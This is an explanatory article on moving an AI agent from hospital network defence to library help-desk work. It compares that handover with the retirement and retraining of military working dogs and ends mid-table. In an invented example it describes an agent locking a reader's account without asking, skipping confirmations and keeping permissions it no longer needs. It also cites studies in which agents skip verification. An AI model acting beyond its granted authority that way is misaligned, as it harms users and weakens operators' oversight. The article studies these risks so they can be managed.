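# Moving an AI agent from emergency or adversarial service to ordinary work: what carries over, and whether to retrain or reset it

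## The handover and the parts of an agent that can change

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, plans a task and carries it out with software tools that let it read files, run commands, send messages and change settings. Many agents now work across many sessions for the same user or on the same system, and they accumulate notes, permissions and procedures. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes agents that build up such material over days or weeks. When an organisation gives an experienced agent a different job, the agent keeps some of this material. This matters most when the agent moves from an emergency or an ongoing fight with attackers to ordinary work, because conduct that protected people in the old job can obstruct them in the new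 one.

A principal is the person or organisation an agent works for and takes instructions from. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, uses the word in nearly this sense. Its principals include the businesses that build on a model and the users who talk to it, and exclude third parties, whose interests the model should weigh but for whom it does not act. A posting is a period of service in one setting under one principal. Carry-over is any effect, useful or harmful, of an earlier posting on behaviour in a later one.

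### From the hospital to the library

In an invented example, a security agent spends 18 months defending a hospital network that criminals probe every day. One successful break-in could close the emergency department. Then the hospital changes its security system and hands the agent to a public library, which wants it to run the help desk, where it would reset passwords, book rooms, extend loans and explain how to use the printers. By then the agent has learned several things from its work at the hospital.

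- Threats are common. At the hospital, a login at three in the morning from an unknown machine was quite often an intruder.
- Delay is costly, because an infected computer that stays connected for ten more minutes can infect a whole ward.
- Some confirmations may be skipped. In the second month the night staff told the agent to stop waking them before it cut off a suspicious account.
- Outsiders are suspect. Anyone without a hospital account was a visitor at best.
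- Certain tools and people are trusted: one scanning program whose alarms the agent acted on at once, and the head of security, whose messages it never questioned.

None of this was a mistake at the hospital. But at the library, a reader who has forgotten her password and tries six times to log in on a borrowed phone looks much like the old attackers, and the agent may lock her account without asking anyone. The agent's suspicion of outsiders suits the library least. People outside the hospital's staff were third parties, some of them hostile, but the outsiders who come to the library's help desk are its users and therefore principals, in Askell and colleagues' sense.

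### Four places where adaptation can sit

A language model's output depends on its weights and the text in its context. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities of the model's possible next actions given weights θ and context c. Experience can therefore affect later behaviour through either c or θ. But the context comes from several sources controlled by different people, and an agent also needs tools to act. Chen and colleagues accordingly split an agent's state into weights, memory, tools and skills, and workflow (the rules that route work between steps and between agents). For a handover, it is more practical to divide the agent by who can change each part: weights, agent memory, standing instructions, and tools with their permissions.

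Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples or tasks. It can change the existing weights, or leave them alone and add an adapter, a small, removable set of extra weights. Only someone who holds the weights can do either, which means the developer or anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights. A customer of a hosted model mostly picks it by name. In Anthropic's *Define your agent*, a guide for customers who build agents on Claude, the model is one field in a configuration.

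Most deployed agents keep their weights frozen and store whatever they learn as text outside the model. Chen and colleagues report this, as do *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Memento-Skills* (Memento-Team, 2026). The Memento-Team attributes this to the cost and complexity of constant updates. To change this, Liu and colleagues propose training the model overnight on each day's sessions, before the user returns, but so far they have tested the method on a four-day benchmark with simulated services. If the hospital's agent is of the usual kind, 18 months of attacks have not changed its weights, unless somebody fine-tuned it on the hospital's logs. It would be natural for a security team to do this, and the effects might not be limited to security work. Askell and colleagues' present understanding is that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a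 model's picture of its own character.

Agent memory is text kept outside the weights between sessions, either raw transcripts or notes the agent wrote. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session starts fresh by default, and whatever the agent built up disappears when the session ends. A customer who wants continuity attaches a memory store, a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a folder. The agent is the main author of these documents, which it reads and writes with ordinary file tools. The customer can also read, correct or delete any note, or make the folder read-only, and the store keeps the earlier version whenever a note changes. Anthropic may delete those versions after 30 days, except for recent versions of notes still in use, so a hospital that wanted a full record of 18 months would have had to export it along the way.

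Memory can strongly affect behaviour. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave simulated agents another agent's memories without changing their written personas, and the recipients' measured behaviour moved about 60% of the way toward the donor's. Memory can also outlast the model, because a new model often inherits the old memory store (*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, 2026). If the library switches to a newer model but keeps the notes, the new model can still read the lessons from the hospital.

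Standing instructions are the text that an operator puts in front of the model at the start of every session, usually called the system prompt. They are the easiest part to inspect and rewrite, and the new principal can normally rewrite them in an afternoon. Google's *Building Managed Agents* offers customers much the same control over instructions, tools and files as Anthropic does. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a template for one kind of agent, which at startup reads a file on who it is, another on whom it is helping, and then its recent daily notes. In a direct chat with its user, it also reads a long-term memory file. If a library took over such an agent from a hospital and rewrote only the file on whom it helps, the agent would have its new principal's name but would still read the hospital's notes at startup.

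Tools decide what an agent can do, and permissions decide whether it must ask before doing it. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three settings: the tool runs at once, the session pauses until a person approves, or the server judges each call and runs it, refuses it or passes it to a person. The built-in tools run at once unless the operator chooses otherwise. A change of permissions applies only to sessions started afterwards, so a session still open from the hospital keeps the hospital's settings. When a customer updates an agent through Anthropic's programming interface, any field left out of the update keeps its old value. If a library sends new instructions but doesn't update the tools, its help desk agent can still cut machines off the network, as it could at the hospital.

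Permissions also tend to remain in place after the reasons for them have gone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an approval option labelled "Yes, don't ask again", and Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains how an organisation can distribute permission settings to all its developers, so people can inherit an approval they never gave. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 cases of failure between people and agents. It classes 44 as overextended authority, in which a user grants authority for one purpose, the conditions change, and nobody renews, narrows or withdraws the grant. Another 56 are cases of gradual drift in the agent's own behaviour.

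One lesson can be stored in several of these places at once. The night staff's request to let them sleep may survive as a note, a line in the system prompt and a tool that runs without approval. If someone fine-tuned the agent on its own logs, the request may also survive in the weights. Deleting the note doesn't remove it from the other places. Some places also constrain the agent more than others. If the library requires approval for account locking, the session stops until a librarian answers, whatever habits the agent has. Without that requirement, only the agent's own judgement can keep it from locking out someone who simply forgot a password.

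### Skill and misplaced habit

The library has good reason to want some carry-over, because an agent that has spent 18 months on a hospital network can read a log, restore a locked account and recognise a fraudulent email, which libraries often receive. These abilities are useful carry-over, or skill. Carry-over is harmful when it is a misplaced habit, meaning a way of acting that suited the old posting but does damage in the new one.

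The Memento-Team measured useful carryover in an agent that writes what it learns into files of instructions and code while its weights stay frozen. Compared with a static version of the system, these files raised accuracy by 13.7 percentage points on a benchmark of general assistant tasks and by 20.8 points on a very hard academic exam. Skills transferred best when the skill library matched the subject structure of the new tasks. Security work and help desk work overlap only in part, so an agent moved from one to the other would probably gain less.

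The same stored text can give an agent both skills and misplaced habits. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a small model 109 tasks in four settings, among them a code repository and a financial database, and let it keep records of its past attempts in its context. The best way of choosing those records raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%. The agent looked things up less often and finished sooner, but it also frequently skipped inspecting the current task and verifying its result. It did so even though each stream of tasks stayed in one setting and the principal never changed. The habit can do more harm when the task changes. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that notes from low-stakes chores led agents to skip confirmation on high-stakes ones. The library's agent moves in the opposite direction, from high stakes to low, where a skipped confirmation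 does less harm each time but may affect far more innocent people.

For this reason, a search of the notes for bad content would probably find little. Chen and colleagues argue that legitimate material becomes unsafe when an agent reuses it beyond the conditions in which it was valid. They also distinguish permission to store something from the authority to let it influence a later decision. This suggests a middle course, in which the library keeps the hospital's notes as a record but stops the agent from treating them as orders.

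The two main remedies are retraining and resetting. Retraining uses new training or experience to replace unwanted behaviour without deleting what the agent learned before. The library might run the agent under a librarian's supervision for a month, correct it each time it treats a reader as an intruder, and let it write new notes from the corrections. Resetting returns some or all of the agent to an earlier state by deleting memory, removing an adapter or restoring saved weights. This can remove useful skills along with the unwanted habit, and it affects only the part that is reset, so clearing the memory folder doesn't change a permission setting. The choice depends on which part of the agent causes the harm and how the agent behaves in tests.

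After a thorough reset, the library may no longer have the same agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines the continuing agent by its identity, memory and executable code, and treats the model and the server as replaceable. On that view, the agent remains the same if its model is replaced, but may not if its memory is wiped, and someone with authority over the agent has to approve its successor. For the library, this is mostly a practical matter of who approves which changes.

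### Why working dogs are a fair comparison

No published study appears to follow an AI agent from a posting like the hospital to one like the library, so the evidence is partial. Experiments on language models, most of them short, show what happens when researchers alter a memory or fine-tune the weights. Research on working dogs covers the whole move from dangerous service to another life, but in an animal rather than an AI agent.

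A military working dog's career resembles the library example in its long training, dangerous work, change of handler and second life, and people have been through this handover with a great many dogs. According to *United States military working dogs from 2019 to 2021* (Discepolo, Farr and colleagues, 2025), the US military selects most of its dogs between the ages of one and three and trains them, usually for both detection and patrol. A dog that qualifies joins a trained handler in a unit, and the pair must earn a certificate together. The dog must serve for eight years. Afterwards a family or a former handler may adopt it, or it may go to another agency, such as a police or fire department.

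A change of handler has effects even when the work stays the same. Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (2018), in *You Are Not My Handler!*, tested nine dogs on detection tasks and found them more accurate and less distracted with a familiar handler than with an unfamiliar one. One handler quoted in *Insights from the field* contrasts a dog with a firearm, which fires the same for whoever holds it. An AI agent is somewhere between the two, because its weights respond the same way to anyone who supplies the same text, but its notes are about particular people. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* reports, however, that a secure bond with an earlier person can help a dog bond with the next.

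The main difference is that nobody can copy a dog or restore it to an earlier state. Alisch and colleagues routinely did both with their agents. They saved each agent's complete state at set times and ran personality tests on the copy while the original continued undisturbed. They also restarted a simulated world from a saved point after swapping two agents' memories. A dog trainer can only add new learning to the old. Evidence from dogs therefore bears on retraining and the return of old habits, but the only evidence on resetting comes from machines.

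## What happens to working dogs after service

Until November 2000, the US military euthanised every dog that did not die while serving, according to Discepolo and colleagues' study of military dogs. Congress then passed *Public Law 106-446* (2000), which allowed police agencies, former handlers and other people capable of caring for the dogs to adopt them. The original bill would have restricted euthanasia to cases of medical need or public safety. A month after the law passed, adoption requests were well below what supporters had hoped for, according to Capital News Service's *Retired military service dogs wait in limbo* (2000).

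Nobody could study a discharged military dog in a family home before 2000, which limits the evidence. Even now, the dogs with the worst behaviour rarely reach one. A kennel master, a unit commander and a veterinarian all have a say in whether a dog is suitable, so the dogs in homes have already been screened.

### The dogs discharged from 2019 to 2021

Discepolo and colleagues were the first to report on all the dogs discharged in a given period since the change of policy, except those in the special operations forces, which keep separate records. They found 1,230 dogs that left service in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. Army veterinarians sorted the dogs by the reason stated in each discharge request, and an animal behaviour specialist handled the behavioural cases. Of the 1,230 dogs, 931 had worked mainly in operational units, 116 had spent at least half their service as practice dogs for student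 handlers, and 183 had never finished training.

Private owners adopted most of the dogs (1,036, or 84.23%), other agencies took 53 (4.31%), and 141 (11.46%) died. Veterinarians euthanised 97 of the dogs that died. Another 43 died naturally, and one died in action. Five causes account for more than 80% of the discharges.

| Reason for discharge | Dogs | Share of all discharges | Average years served | Dogs from operational units |
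|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease of joints, muscles, spine or nerves | 615 | 50.0% | 7.4 | 540 |
| Training (failed tasks, poor stamina) | 176 | 14.3% | 5.2 | 86 |
| Fear and anxiety | 112 | 9.1% | 3.4 | 54 |
| Cancer | 83 | 6.7% | 7.2 | 75 |
| Heat injury | 41 | 3.3% | 3.9 | 23 |

Dogs typically leave service because their bodies wear out. Fear ends far fewer careers but accounts for more lost service. The 112 frightened dogs fell a combined 515 years short of the required eight years each, compared with 357 years for the 615 dogs with joint, muscle or nerve disease. Frightened dogs were also often dangerous to people, since 71 of the 112 (63%) also showed aggression.

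### Why fear discharges become rarer with service

Discepolo and colleagues found that with each additional year of service, the odds that a dog's discharge was for fear fell by 29%, which compounds to a drop of more than 80% over five years. One would expect the opposite if danger gradually wore dogs down.

Some dogs may get used to danger, but the figure could look the same if none did, because of survivorship bias. The dogs with long careers are the ones that could tolerate the work from the start. Suppose that 100 dogs enter service and that the ten that cannot bear gunfire all leave within two years. After that, no dogs are discharged for fear, even though service has not made any of them braver.

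The study's design also contributes, because it included only discharged dogs. The analysis therefore compares reasons for leaving and cannot give the risk of fear among dogs still at work. The odds that a discharge was for joint, muscle or nerve disease rose by about 27% with each year of service, as did the odds for cancer. Even if the same number of dogs became too frightened to work every year, fear would account for a shrinking share of discharges as these diseases became more common reasons for leaving.

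Of the 112 frightened dogs, 58 were trainees or practice dogs. Fear accounts for 19% of discharges in those two groups and 6% among operational dogs. The comparison is not quite fair, because the dogs in the trainee group all left early, before they could be discharged for old age. Still, many of the frightened dogs never reached an operational unit, so combat cannot have caused their fear. How much combat contributed to fear in the other dogs is unknown, because Discepolo and colleagues had no data on deployments, handlers or housing.

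The same caution applies to an AI agent's long service record. If the hospital in the earlier example had tried several agents and kept the one that coped best, that agent's good conduct after 18 months would be weak evidence of how constant attack affects agents in general.

### Another job

Besides being retrained or retired, dogs that are young enough and show promise can be transferred to another agency. After adjusting for length of service, breed and other characteristics, Discepolo and colleagues found that transferred dogs had nearly nine times the odds of having been discharged for fear that adopted dogs had, and dogs that died had about 2.7 times the odds.

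The result surprised the researchers, who point to screening before adoption as one explanation. A dog with a history of aggression is less likely to qualify for a family home, and if staff cannot handle it safely they may consider euthanasia. On this reading, the outcomes reflect what officials thought each dog was fit for, not how it behaved afterwards. Despite the ratio, most of the frightened dogs did not go to other agencies. Only 53 dogs in the whole study did, which is less than half the number that left because of fear.

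The transferred dogs were mostly beginners. They had served 1.6 years on average, and only three of the 53 had been operational. The study therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that the military often looks for other work for a young dog that does not suit its first job. It has almost no data on moving veterans and none on how the dogs did in their new posts, so it is unknown, for example, whether a dog that feared gunfire did well at a fire department.

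A larger group of dogs trained for war moved to new posts and homes in 2014. The US Army had bought and trained them to detect bombs in Afghanistan, and it assigned each dog to a soldier for one deployment, then to another temporary handler. The DoD Inspector General examined what happened when the programme closed in *The Army's Tactical Explosive Detection Dog Disposition Process from 2011 to 2014* (2018). By the official count of 229 dogs, more than half went on to other working posts, 70 with other Army units and 63 with federal, state and local agencies. Another 40 went to handlers and 47 to private individuals, and nine had died.

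These dogs would have been useful to follow, but the Army never entered them in the military's tracking system, and the inspector general found three more whose fate the records did not show. The Army had also left itself little time. It turned down a one-year contract extension costing $3.5 million and took ten extra days instead. Army Times' *Army adopted out aggressive bomb-sniffing dogs to families with young children* (2018) describes one result in its headline. The Marine Corps, which had more than 600 similar dogs, planned their dispersal in advance and allowed time to review applications. A rushed handover may contribute as much to bad placements as anything a dog learned in Afghanistan.

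### What is known about dogs in their new homes

No published study appears to have measured the behaviour at home of a representative group of retired military or police dogs. Part of the reason is that the US Department of Defense has no further responsibility for a dog once someone adopts it, as *Medical Conditions and Care for End-of-Service Military Working Dogs* (2017) reports. Congress requested this review from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, because of worries that deployment might leave dogs with later health problems. But the auditors worked from military medical records, which they could obtain for 421 of the 772 dogs adopted in 2014 and 2015. The most common entries concerned skin, ears and teeth.

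GAO also found that 74 of the 365 military dogs adopted in 2015 had probably never deployed, either because they failed to qualify or because they left the programme before the age of three. An owner's report that one of these dogs is nervous is therefore not evidence about the effects of combat.

The best figures on police dogs come from New Zealand. Worth, Sandford and colleagues (2013), in *Causes of loss or retirement from active duty*, asked handlers about every dog they had worked with and received usable answers on 182, of which 134 had left service. The pattern resembles the American one. Of the 94 dogs that retired, 61 did so because they could no longer manage the physical demands and five because of behavioural problems. Handlers gave behaviour as the main reason for four of the 24 cases of euthanasia. They answered from memory, sometimes about events more than ten years earlier,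 and the survey did not cover the dogs' lives after service. Retired police dogs usually stay with their old handlers as family pets, and keeping the same principal makes their move easier than the one from the hospital to the library.

Of the five dogs retired for behaviour in New Zealand, two were too aggressive, one was scared, one lacked aggression and one lacked drive. The last two might have made very good pets. Stephens-Lewis and Schenke (2025), in *'Obedient, but cheeky'*, asked 175 people, most of them dog owners, what they wanted in a dog, and the undesirable traits they named included high energy and a high prey drive, the urge to chase and seize. Military buyers test for something close to these traits, since candidates must show an aptitude for searching and for catching people. A dog can therefore be difficult at home because of what the military selected it for, even before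 it is trained or exposed to danger.

Bean's small student survey, *How assistance, service and sporting dogs adjust to retirement*, covered about 60 owners of retired dogs, recruited through personal contacts and social media in January 2023. Behavioural issues affected 55.6% of the dogs, most commonly high prey drive, general anxiety and distress when left alone. Sporting dogs had the most behavioural problems and military dogs the most physical ones. The percentages deserve little weight because the sample was small and self-selected, but the survey doesn't support the idea that danger during service is the main cause of problems in retirement.

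### Danger, kennel life and breeding

Laboratory beagles rehomed as pets go through as complete a change of life as retired working dogs but have never faced danger, so comparing the two can help show how much danger matters. Döring, Nick and colleagues (2017), in *How do rehomed laboratory beagles behave in everyday situations?*, followed 145 beagles from a German pharmaceutical company into private homes. Most had lived alone in indoor kennels of six square metres, with a daily run outside. The researchers interviewed the new owners one week and twelve weeks after adoption. At six weeks, they visited 74 of the dogs, watched them at home with their owners and joined them on a walk.

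On the whole the beagles adapted well. Four fifths walked on the lead without pulling, 92% stayed relaxed as a car went by, and owners returned only nine of the 145. But they also had difficulties that anyone who has adopted a working dog would recognize. When the tester rang the doorbell and came in as a visitor, 27% of the dogs reacted with fear or avoidance, and 46% shied away from a vacuum cleaner. At twelve weeks, 39% of owners reported house soiling. The share of dogs with problems when left alone rose from 14% in the first week to 28% in the twelfth.

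Barnard, Flint and colleagues (2023), in *Management and behavioral factors associated with rehoming outcomes of dogs*, studied retired breeding dogs, another group that had lived in kennels for a long time but had not seen combat. In 30 American commercial kennels, they tested how 590 dogs reacted to a stranger who approached the pen, opened it and reached for them, and then to objects such as a traffic cone and an umbrella. Between 24% and 34% of the dogs reacted fearfully at each stage of the stranger's approach. Dogs that were less sociable in the kennel showed more fear of both strangers and things at home a month after adoption. Follow-up is again the weak point, because only 32 owners answered the later questionnaire.

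Fear of visitors, fear of household objects and distress when alone can all appear without any exposure to danger, so in a retired military dog they are poor evidence that war caused them. Some problems come from gaps in learning rather than carry-over. A beagle that soils the carpet has probably never had a chance to learn house rules, and erasing its past, even if that were possible, wouldn't teach it them. An AI agent could have the same kind of gap. If the hospital's agent handles room bookings badly, it has probably never done any before and needs to be taught how.

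The quality of kennel life matters too. Barnard and colleagues found that dogs were less sociable in kennels where each caretaker looked after more animals. An inspection in August 2024 found 230 military dogs in non-training status with too few people to look after them. According to the news report *DOD IG* (2026), these dogs had more disease, injuries and behavioural problems than dogs at operational units. Dogs at operational units should have had more of these problems if active duty did most of the harm, although some of the 230 may have been out of training because they already had such problems.

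Breeding and early life also affect how dogs fare. Discepolo and colleagues found that the odds of a fear discharge were 65% lower for German shepherds than for Belgian Malinois, the other main military breed. Among the beagles, dogs bought from commercial breeders scored about 0.8 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 3, than dogs bred at the research facility, mainly because of dogs from two German breeders. Döring and colleagues still found this difference six weeks after the dogs moved to new homes.

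Some dogs do develop a form of post-traumatic stress after combat. But nobody has yet compared dogs of the same breed, source and kennel history that differ only in whether they faced danger, so there is no good estimate of how much danger contributes to later behavior problems. The comparison is much easier for an AI agent. The library could give the same requests to a fresh copy of the model that has never seen the hospital's notes. If that copy also locks readers out too readily, the notes are not the cause.

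### A new handler

The change of handler is the only part of the handover that researchers have tested in a direct experiment. Jamieson and colleagues found that nine dogs worked better for a familiar handler. The dogs had been trained for three months to find tiger droppings. Each dog then searched lines of bricks with the woman who had trained it, and separately with a woman of similar experience whom it met on the first day of testing. The new handler had notes on every dog and about half an hour of supervised practice.

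On average, the dogs found 85% of the targets with the trainer and 48% with the newcomer, but results varied widely between dogs. Three found every target for both women. Three others found none for the newcomer, although one of them had found 15 out of 16 for the trainer, and these three dogs account for about 60% of the total drop. Their sense of smell had not changed within a few days, so they still had the skill but did not use it for the newcomer.

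False alarms did not increase. With the newcomer, the dogs correctly passed over 99% of the bricks without a target, slightly more than with the trainer. But a dog that never signals would score perfectly on that measure. Anyone who judged the handover by false alarms alone would have called it a success. A library would make the same mistake if it counted only how many readers its agent wrongly locks out, since an agent that has stopped watching for intruders would do very well.

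The experiment was small, with two handlers and no professional detection dogs, and it cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of the bond that comes with three months of training. Over four sessions the dogs improved with the trainer and not with the newcomer, but those sessions took only two days. The Belgian military treats a dog and its new handler as fully operational after two weeks. Jamieson and colleagues doubt that this is always long enough, and nobody has measured how long the adjustment takes.

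## How dogs are retrained and why old responses return

Trainers can only add to what a dog learned in service, so the old learning usually remains and can affect the dog's behaviour again when circumstances change. Much of the evidence comes from rats and pigeons, but researchers have also tested detection dogs.

### Treating a fear of slammed doors

A military dog that served on a base under regular attack may learn to fear gunfire because it often came just before explosions and panic. In the dog's new home, a slammed door can sound enough like a shot to make it tremble, bark and scramble for the exit.

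Extinction is the decline of a learned response when it no longer brings the expected result. A dog that has learned to expect danger when a door slams will react less after many harmless slams. The same process weakens actions that a dog learned for a reward. A detection dog trained to sit beside hidden explosives will eventually stop sitting if its handler no longer gives it a ball. At first it may try harder, and a trainer who gives up then may wrongly conclude that the method has failed.

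Exposing a frightened dog to repeated loud slams is risky because the noise is unpleasant in itself and may make the dog more afraid. Desensitisation starts with a version of the sound too quiet to frighten the dog.

1. The owner finds a level at which the dog notices the sound but stays relaxed, such as a quiet recording of a slamming door.
2. The owner plays the recording at that level until the dog ignores it.
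3. The owner turns the volume up slightly and repeats the exercise.
4. If the dog tenses or refuses food, the owner goes back to the last level it tolerated.
5. Once the dog is calm at full volume, the owner moves on to real doors, first in one room and then elsewhere.

Counterconditioning teaches the dog to associate the sound with something it likes. The door slams, and a second later the trainer gives the dog a piece of chicken. The order matters because if the chicken came first, the dog might learn that chicken means a slam is coming. After enough repetitions, the dog hears the door and looks for food. Trainers often combine the two methods by following each quiet slam with chicken, so that the dog is never very frightened while it learns to welcome the sound.

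### Traumatised military dogs

The Joint Trauma System's *Canine Posttraumatic Stress (C-PTS) and Canine Posttraumatic Stress Disorder (C-PTSD)* (2025), a US military guideline, covers dogs that change after a traumatic event such as an explosion or a firefight. A dog has canine posttraumatic stress if the signs appear within 30 days of the event, and canine posttraumatic stress disorder if they persist or first appear after that. Dogs with the disorder, which is the chronic form, are less likely to recover and return to work. Some dogs show no obvious signs at first, and some handlers wait before asking for help, so more than 30 days may have passed when a veterinarian first examines the dog.

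An affected dog may panic at sights or sounds connected with the event, startle at noises, avoid places where it works or lose interest in its tasks. Its sleep may change, and its heart rate and blood pressure may stay high. It may also become more or less aggressive, watchful or close to its handler, so a veterinarian needs to know how it behaved before the event. Under the guideline, veterinarians must also rule out brain injury, pain, and hearing or sight problems, and check whether the dog was already fearful. That last check is important because, as the discharge records showed, many frightened military dogs never reached an operational unit.

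Treatment begins with removing the dog from the situation that triggered the signs. A veterinary officer may approve an anti-anxiety drug. The handler plays with the dog, grooms it and gives it short, simple tasks it is known to succeed at, in a quiet place. The dog should stay out of combat until a veterinary officer has examined it. The guideline cites ongoing research in which dogs did better when they were diagnosed early and their own handlers carried out early desensitisation and counterconditioning. Dogs that do not improve go elsewhere for specialist care, because the guideline rules out long-term treatment in a deployed setting.

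*Battling Canine Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Rosa, 2016) describes the next stage, based on a talk by Walter Burghardt, then head of behavioural medicine for the military's dogs. At the home base, staff spend up to four months desensitising and counterconditioning the dog in settings like those that distressed it. If this fails, the dog either gets other duties or retires and can be adopted. At least half of the dogs can reportedly stay on duty with a personal care plan, compared with fewer than a quarter without intensive treatment.

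Those figures are weak evidence. They come from a trade magazine's account of a conference talk, which drew partly on a press release and gave no number of dogs or length of follow-up. It is also unclear how staff chose which dogs to treat. If they chose the dogs most likely to recover, the treated group would have done better even if the treatment had no effect. A dog's return to duty is also little evidence of how it would cope in a family home. The Joint Trauma System now asks for annual figures on how many dogs develop the condition, need medication for more than 90 days or leave service because of it, which could eventually provide better evidence.

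### Why extinguished responses return

Extinguished responses often come back with no further training, which would not happen if extinction destroyed the original learning, as some early theories held. The psychologist Mark Bouton and others concluded that the animal keeps the first lesson and adds a second one that suppresses it. The dog in the example would know both that bangs mean danger and that bangs in this house are harmless.

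Renewal is the return of an extinguished response when the animal leaves the setting in which it was extinguished. *Dogs' Scent Detection Performance with Rapidly Changing Targets* (Chia, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Waikato, summarises experiments that Bouton and colleagues published in 2011. Rats learned to press a lever for food in one chamber. The researchers then stopped the food, either in the same chamber or in a different one, until the rats pressed much less. When they moved the rats out of the chamber where the food had stopped, the rats began pressing again. Renewal was stronger when the rats returned to the original chamber, but it also occurred when training and extinction had taken place in one chamber and the rats then moved to another. Twelve extinction sessions prevented renewal no better than four. An earlier study had found that extended extinction could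 eliminate it, so it is unclear how much repetition helps.

If the same applies to the frightened dog, it could stay calm when a door bangs at home but panic when one bangs in a hotel. The dog's first lesson that bangs are dangerous carries over to new places more easily than its later lesson that they are harmless. The military therefore has good reason to treat dogs in settings that resemble combat, since a dog that has recovered only in a quiet clinic may relapse outside it.

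Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response after time has passed. Ivan Pavlov described it in the 1920s. His dogs salivated at a signal for food and stopped when he repeated the signal without feeding them, but after a rest the signal made them salivate again. A dog that ends Friday's session calm may therefore react on Monday, and a test straight after training will overstate how well the training worked.

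An unplanned two-month break for building work had a similar effect in Chia's experiment. Her dogs had learned to alert to one chemical and ignore plain water. In their worst sessions after the break, the five dogs alerted to 75%, 58%, 42%, 25% and 25% of the water samples. They missed almost none of the real targets, so they still knew what to alert to, but they had become worse at holding back. They regained this restraint quickly with practice. This was not a clean test of spontaneous recovery, because the renovation may also have changed the setting.

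An animal also tends to relearn an extinguished response faster than it first learned it. A dog may have taken months under fire to become afraid of bangs, but after successful treatment a few bad experiences might make it afraid again. Even meeting the original danger without the signal can revive the fear of the signal, as Rescorla and Heth found in 1975. For a retired military dog, one night of fireworks could undo some of the retraining with doors.

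Old behaviour can also return when its replacement is no longer rewarded, which is called resurgence. A dog that has learned to go to its mat for a treat when a door slams, instead of barking, may bark again if the treats stop. Chia describes a study by Sweeney and Shahan in which pigeons learned to peck one key, switched to another when only that one brought food, and went back to the first when neither did. When the researchers repeated the last two stages, the pigeons returned to the first key less than before. Repeated retraining may therefore reduce relapse, even if a single round doesn't prevent it.

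### Dogs that change targets

A detection dog that moves to a different kind of work may have to ignore scents it was once rewarded for finding. Maughan, Gadberry and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating canines*, advise against such moves. Dogs can remember a trained odour for more than a year without encountering it, and trainers may need a long time to be confident that the alert is extinguished. If a former drug dog alerts to drugs while searching for bombs, the police may evacuate a building needlessly.

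Chia tested how well dogs can switch from one target scent to another. She trained five pet dogs to put their noses into a port and hold still when they smelled the target. An automated carousel presented 17 samples in each session, five of them containing the target, while the researcher stayed out of the room. Once a dog was reliable on one scent, Chia made another scent the target and stopped rewarding alerts to the old one. She repeated this until each dog had worked with four targets.

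All five dogs learned every new target, and they gave up old ones faster as the experiment went on. By the end of extinction, they alerted to the first target only 13% of the time. Chia then left that scent out while the dogs learned their third target. When it reappeared during work on the fourth, they alerted to it 84% of the time over the first five sessions. Even the dog with the smallest relapse alerted 73% of the time. The dogs then learned to ignore the scent again, in some cases within a few sessions.

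Only three dogs encountered the second target again after extinction. One relapsed, one alerted about as often on average as it had at the end of extinction, and the third didn't alert at all.

The jump from 13% to 84% probably overstates how much old learning came back. At the start of each phase, Chia counted a nose-hold of about half a second as an alert, then raised the requirement to five seconds as the dogs improved. A brief sniff that would not have counted late in one phase could therefore count early in the next. One chemical that had never been a target also drew more alerts when it reappeared at the start of the fourth phase, and old learning cannot explain that increase. Chia interpreted the return of alerts to the first target as renewal, but more than a week had also passed, so spontaneous recovery may have contributed.

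### Skills that fade in quiet places

Extinction also affects behaviour that people want to keep. A dog may search an airport for months without finding a bomb, and it learns from every empty search that searching there is pointless.

In *The role of context specificity in learning*, Gazit, Goldblatt and Terkel (2005) led seven highly trained explosives dogs alternately along two very similar paths, one that always had five hidden explosives and one that had none. Within a few sessions the dogs were searching less on the empty path but as keenly as before on the other. The researchers then worked the dogs only on the formerly empty path and hid one explosive there every fourth day. The dogs were significantly less likely to find it than they had been to find explosives in the first experiment.

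On a third path, new to the dogs but much like the others, they searched with more motivation and found more explosives, although explosives were just as rare there. They still had the skill but had learned that one particular path, which had been empty, was not worth searching. Even after 12 daily sessions with an explosive on that path every time, they had not regained their usual motivation there.

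Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues (2015) tested a possible remedy in *Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies*. They trained 21 dogs to detect three explosives and one harmless odour, then divided them into three groups of seven. For about six weeks the dogs searched a closed school, where one group found explosives, another found only the harmless odour and the last found nothing. Slides on the same experiment by Angle and Waggoner (2021), *Vigilance of Detector Dogs in Repetitive Searches*, report that the dogs with nothing to find were searching less thoroughly after only three searches. When targets were put back in the school at the end, these dogs detected 23% of them. But on refresher days at their original training site, up to a week before this test, they had done as well as the other groups.

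The dogs that had found only the harmless odour detected explosives as well as the dogs that had been finding explosives all along. Occasional harmless finds had been enough to keep them searching. In *Maintaining performance in searching dogs*, Thrailkill, Porritt and colleagues found the same benefit from a second, irrelevant target in a laboratory model with rats.

*A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I* (Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues, 2023) shows which part of a detection dog's task breaks down. The dog first searches, then alerts if it smells the target. Finding the target rewards the search, and food or a toy rewards the alert. When targets are rare, most searches go unrewarded, but an alert to a real target is still rewarded every time. The researchers therefore expected the dogs to search less but recognise the target just as well.

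Researchers trained 18 shelter dogs to find smokeless powder in two almost identical rooms, each with three ports to sniff. At first, 90% of trials in both rooms included the powder. The researchers then cut the figure to 10% in one room for five daily sessions and kept it at 90% in the other.

| Average over the five sessions | Powder in 90% of trials | Powder in 10% of trials |
|---|---|---|
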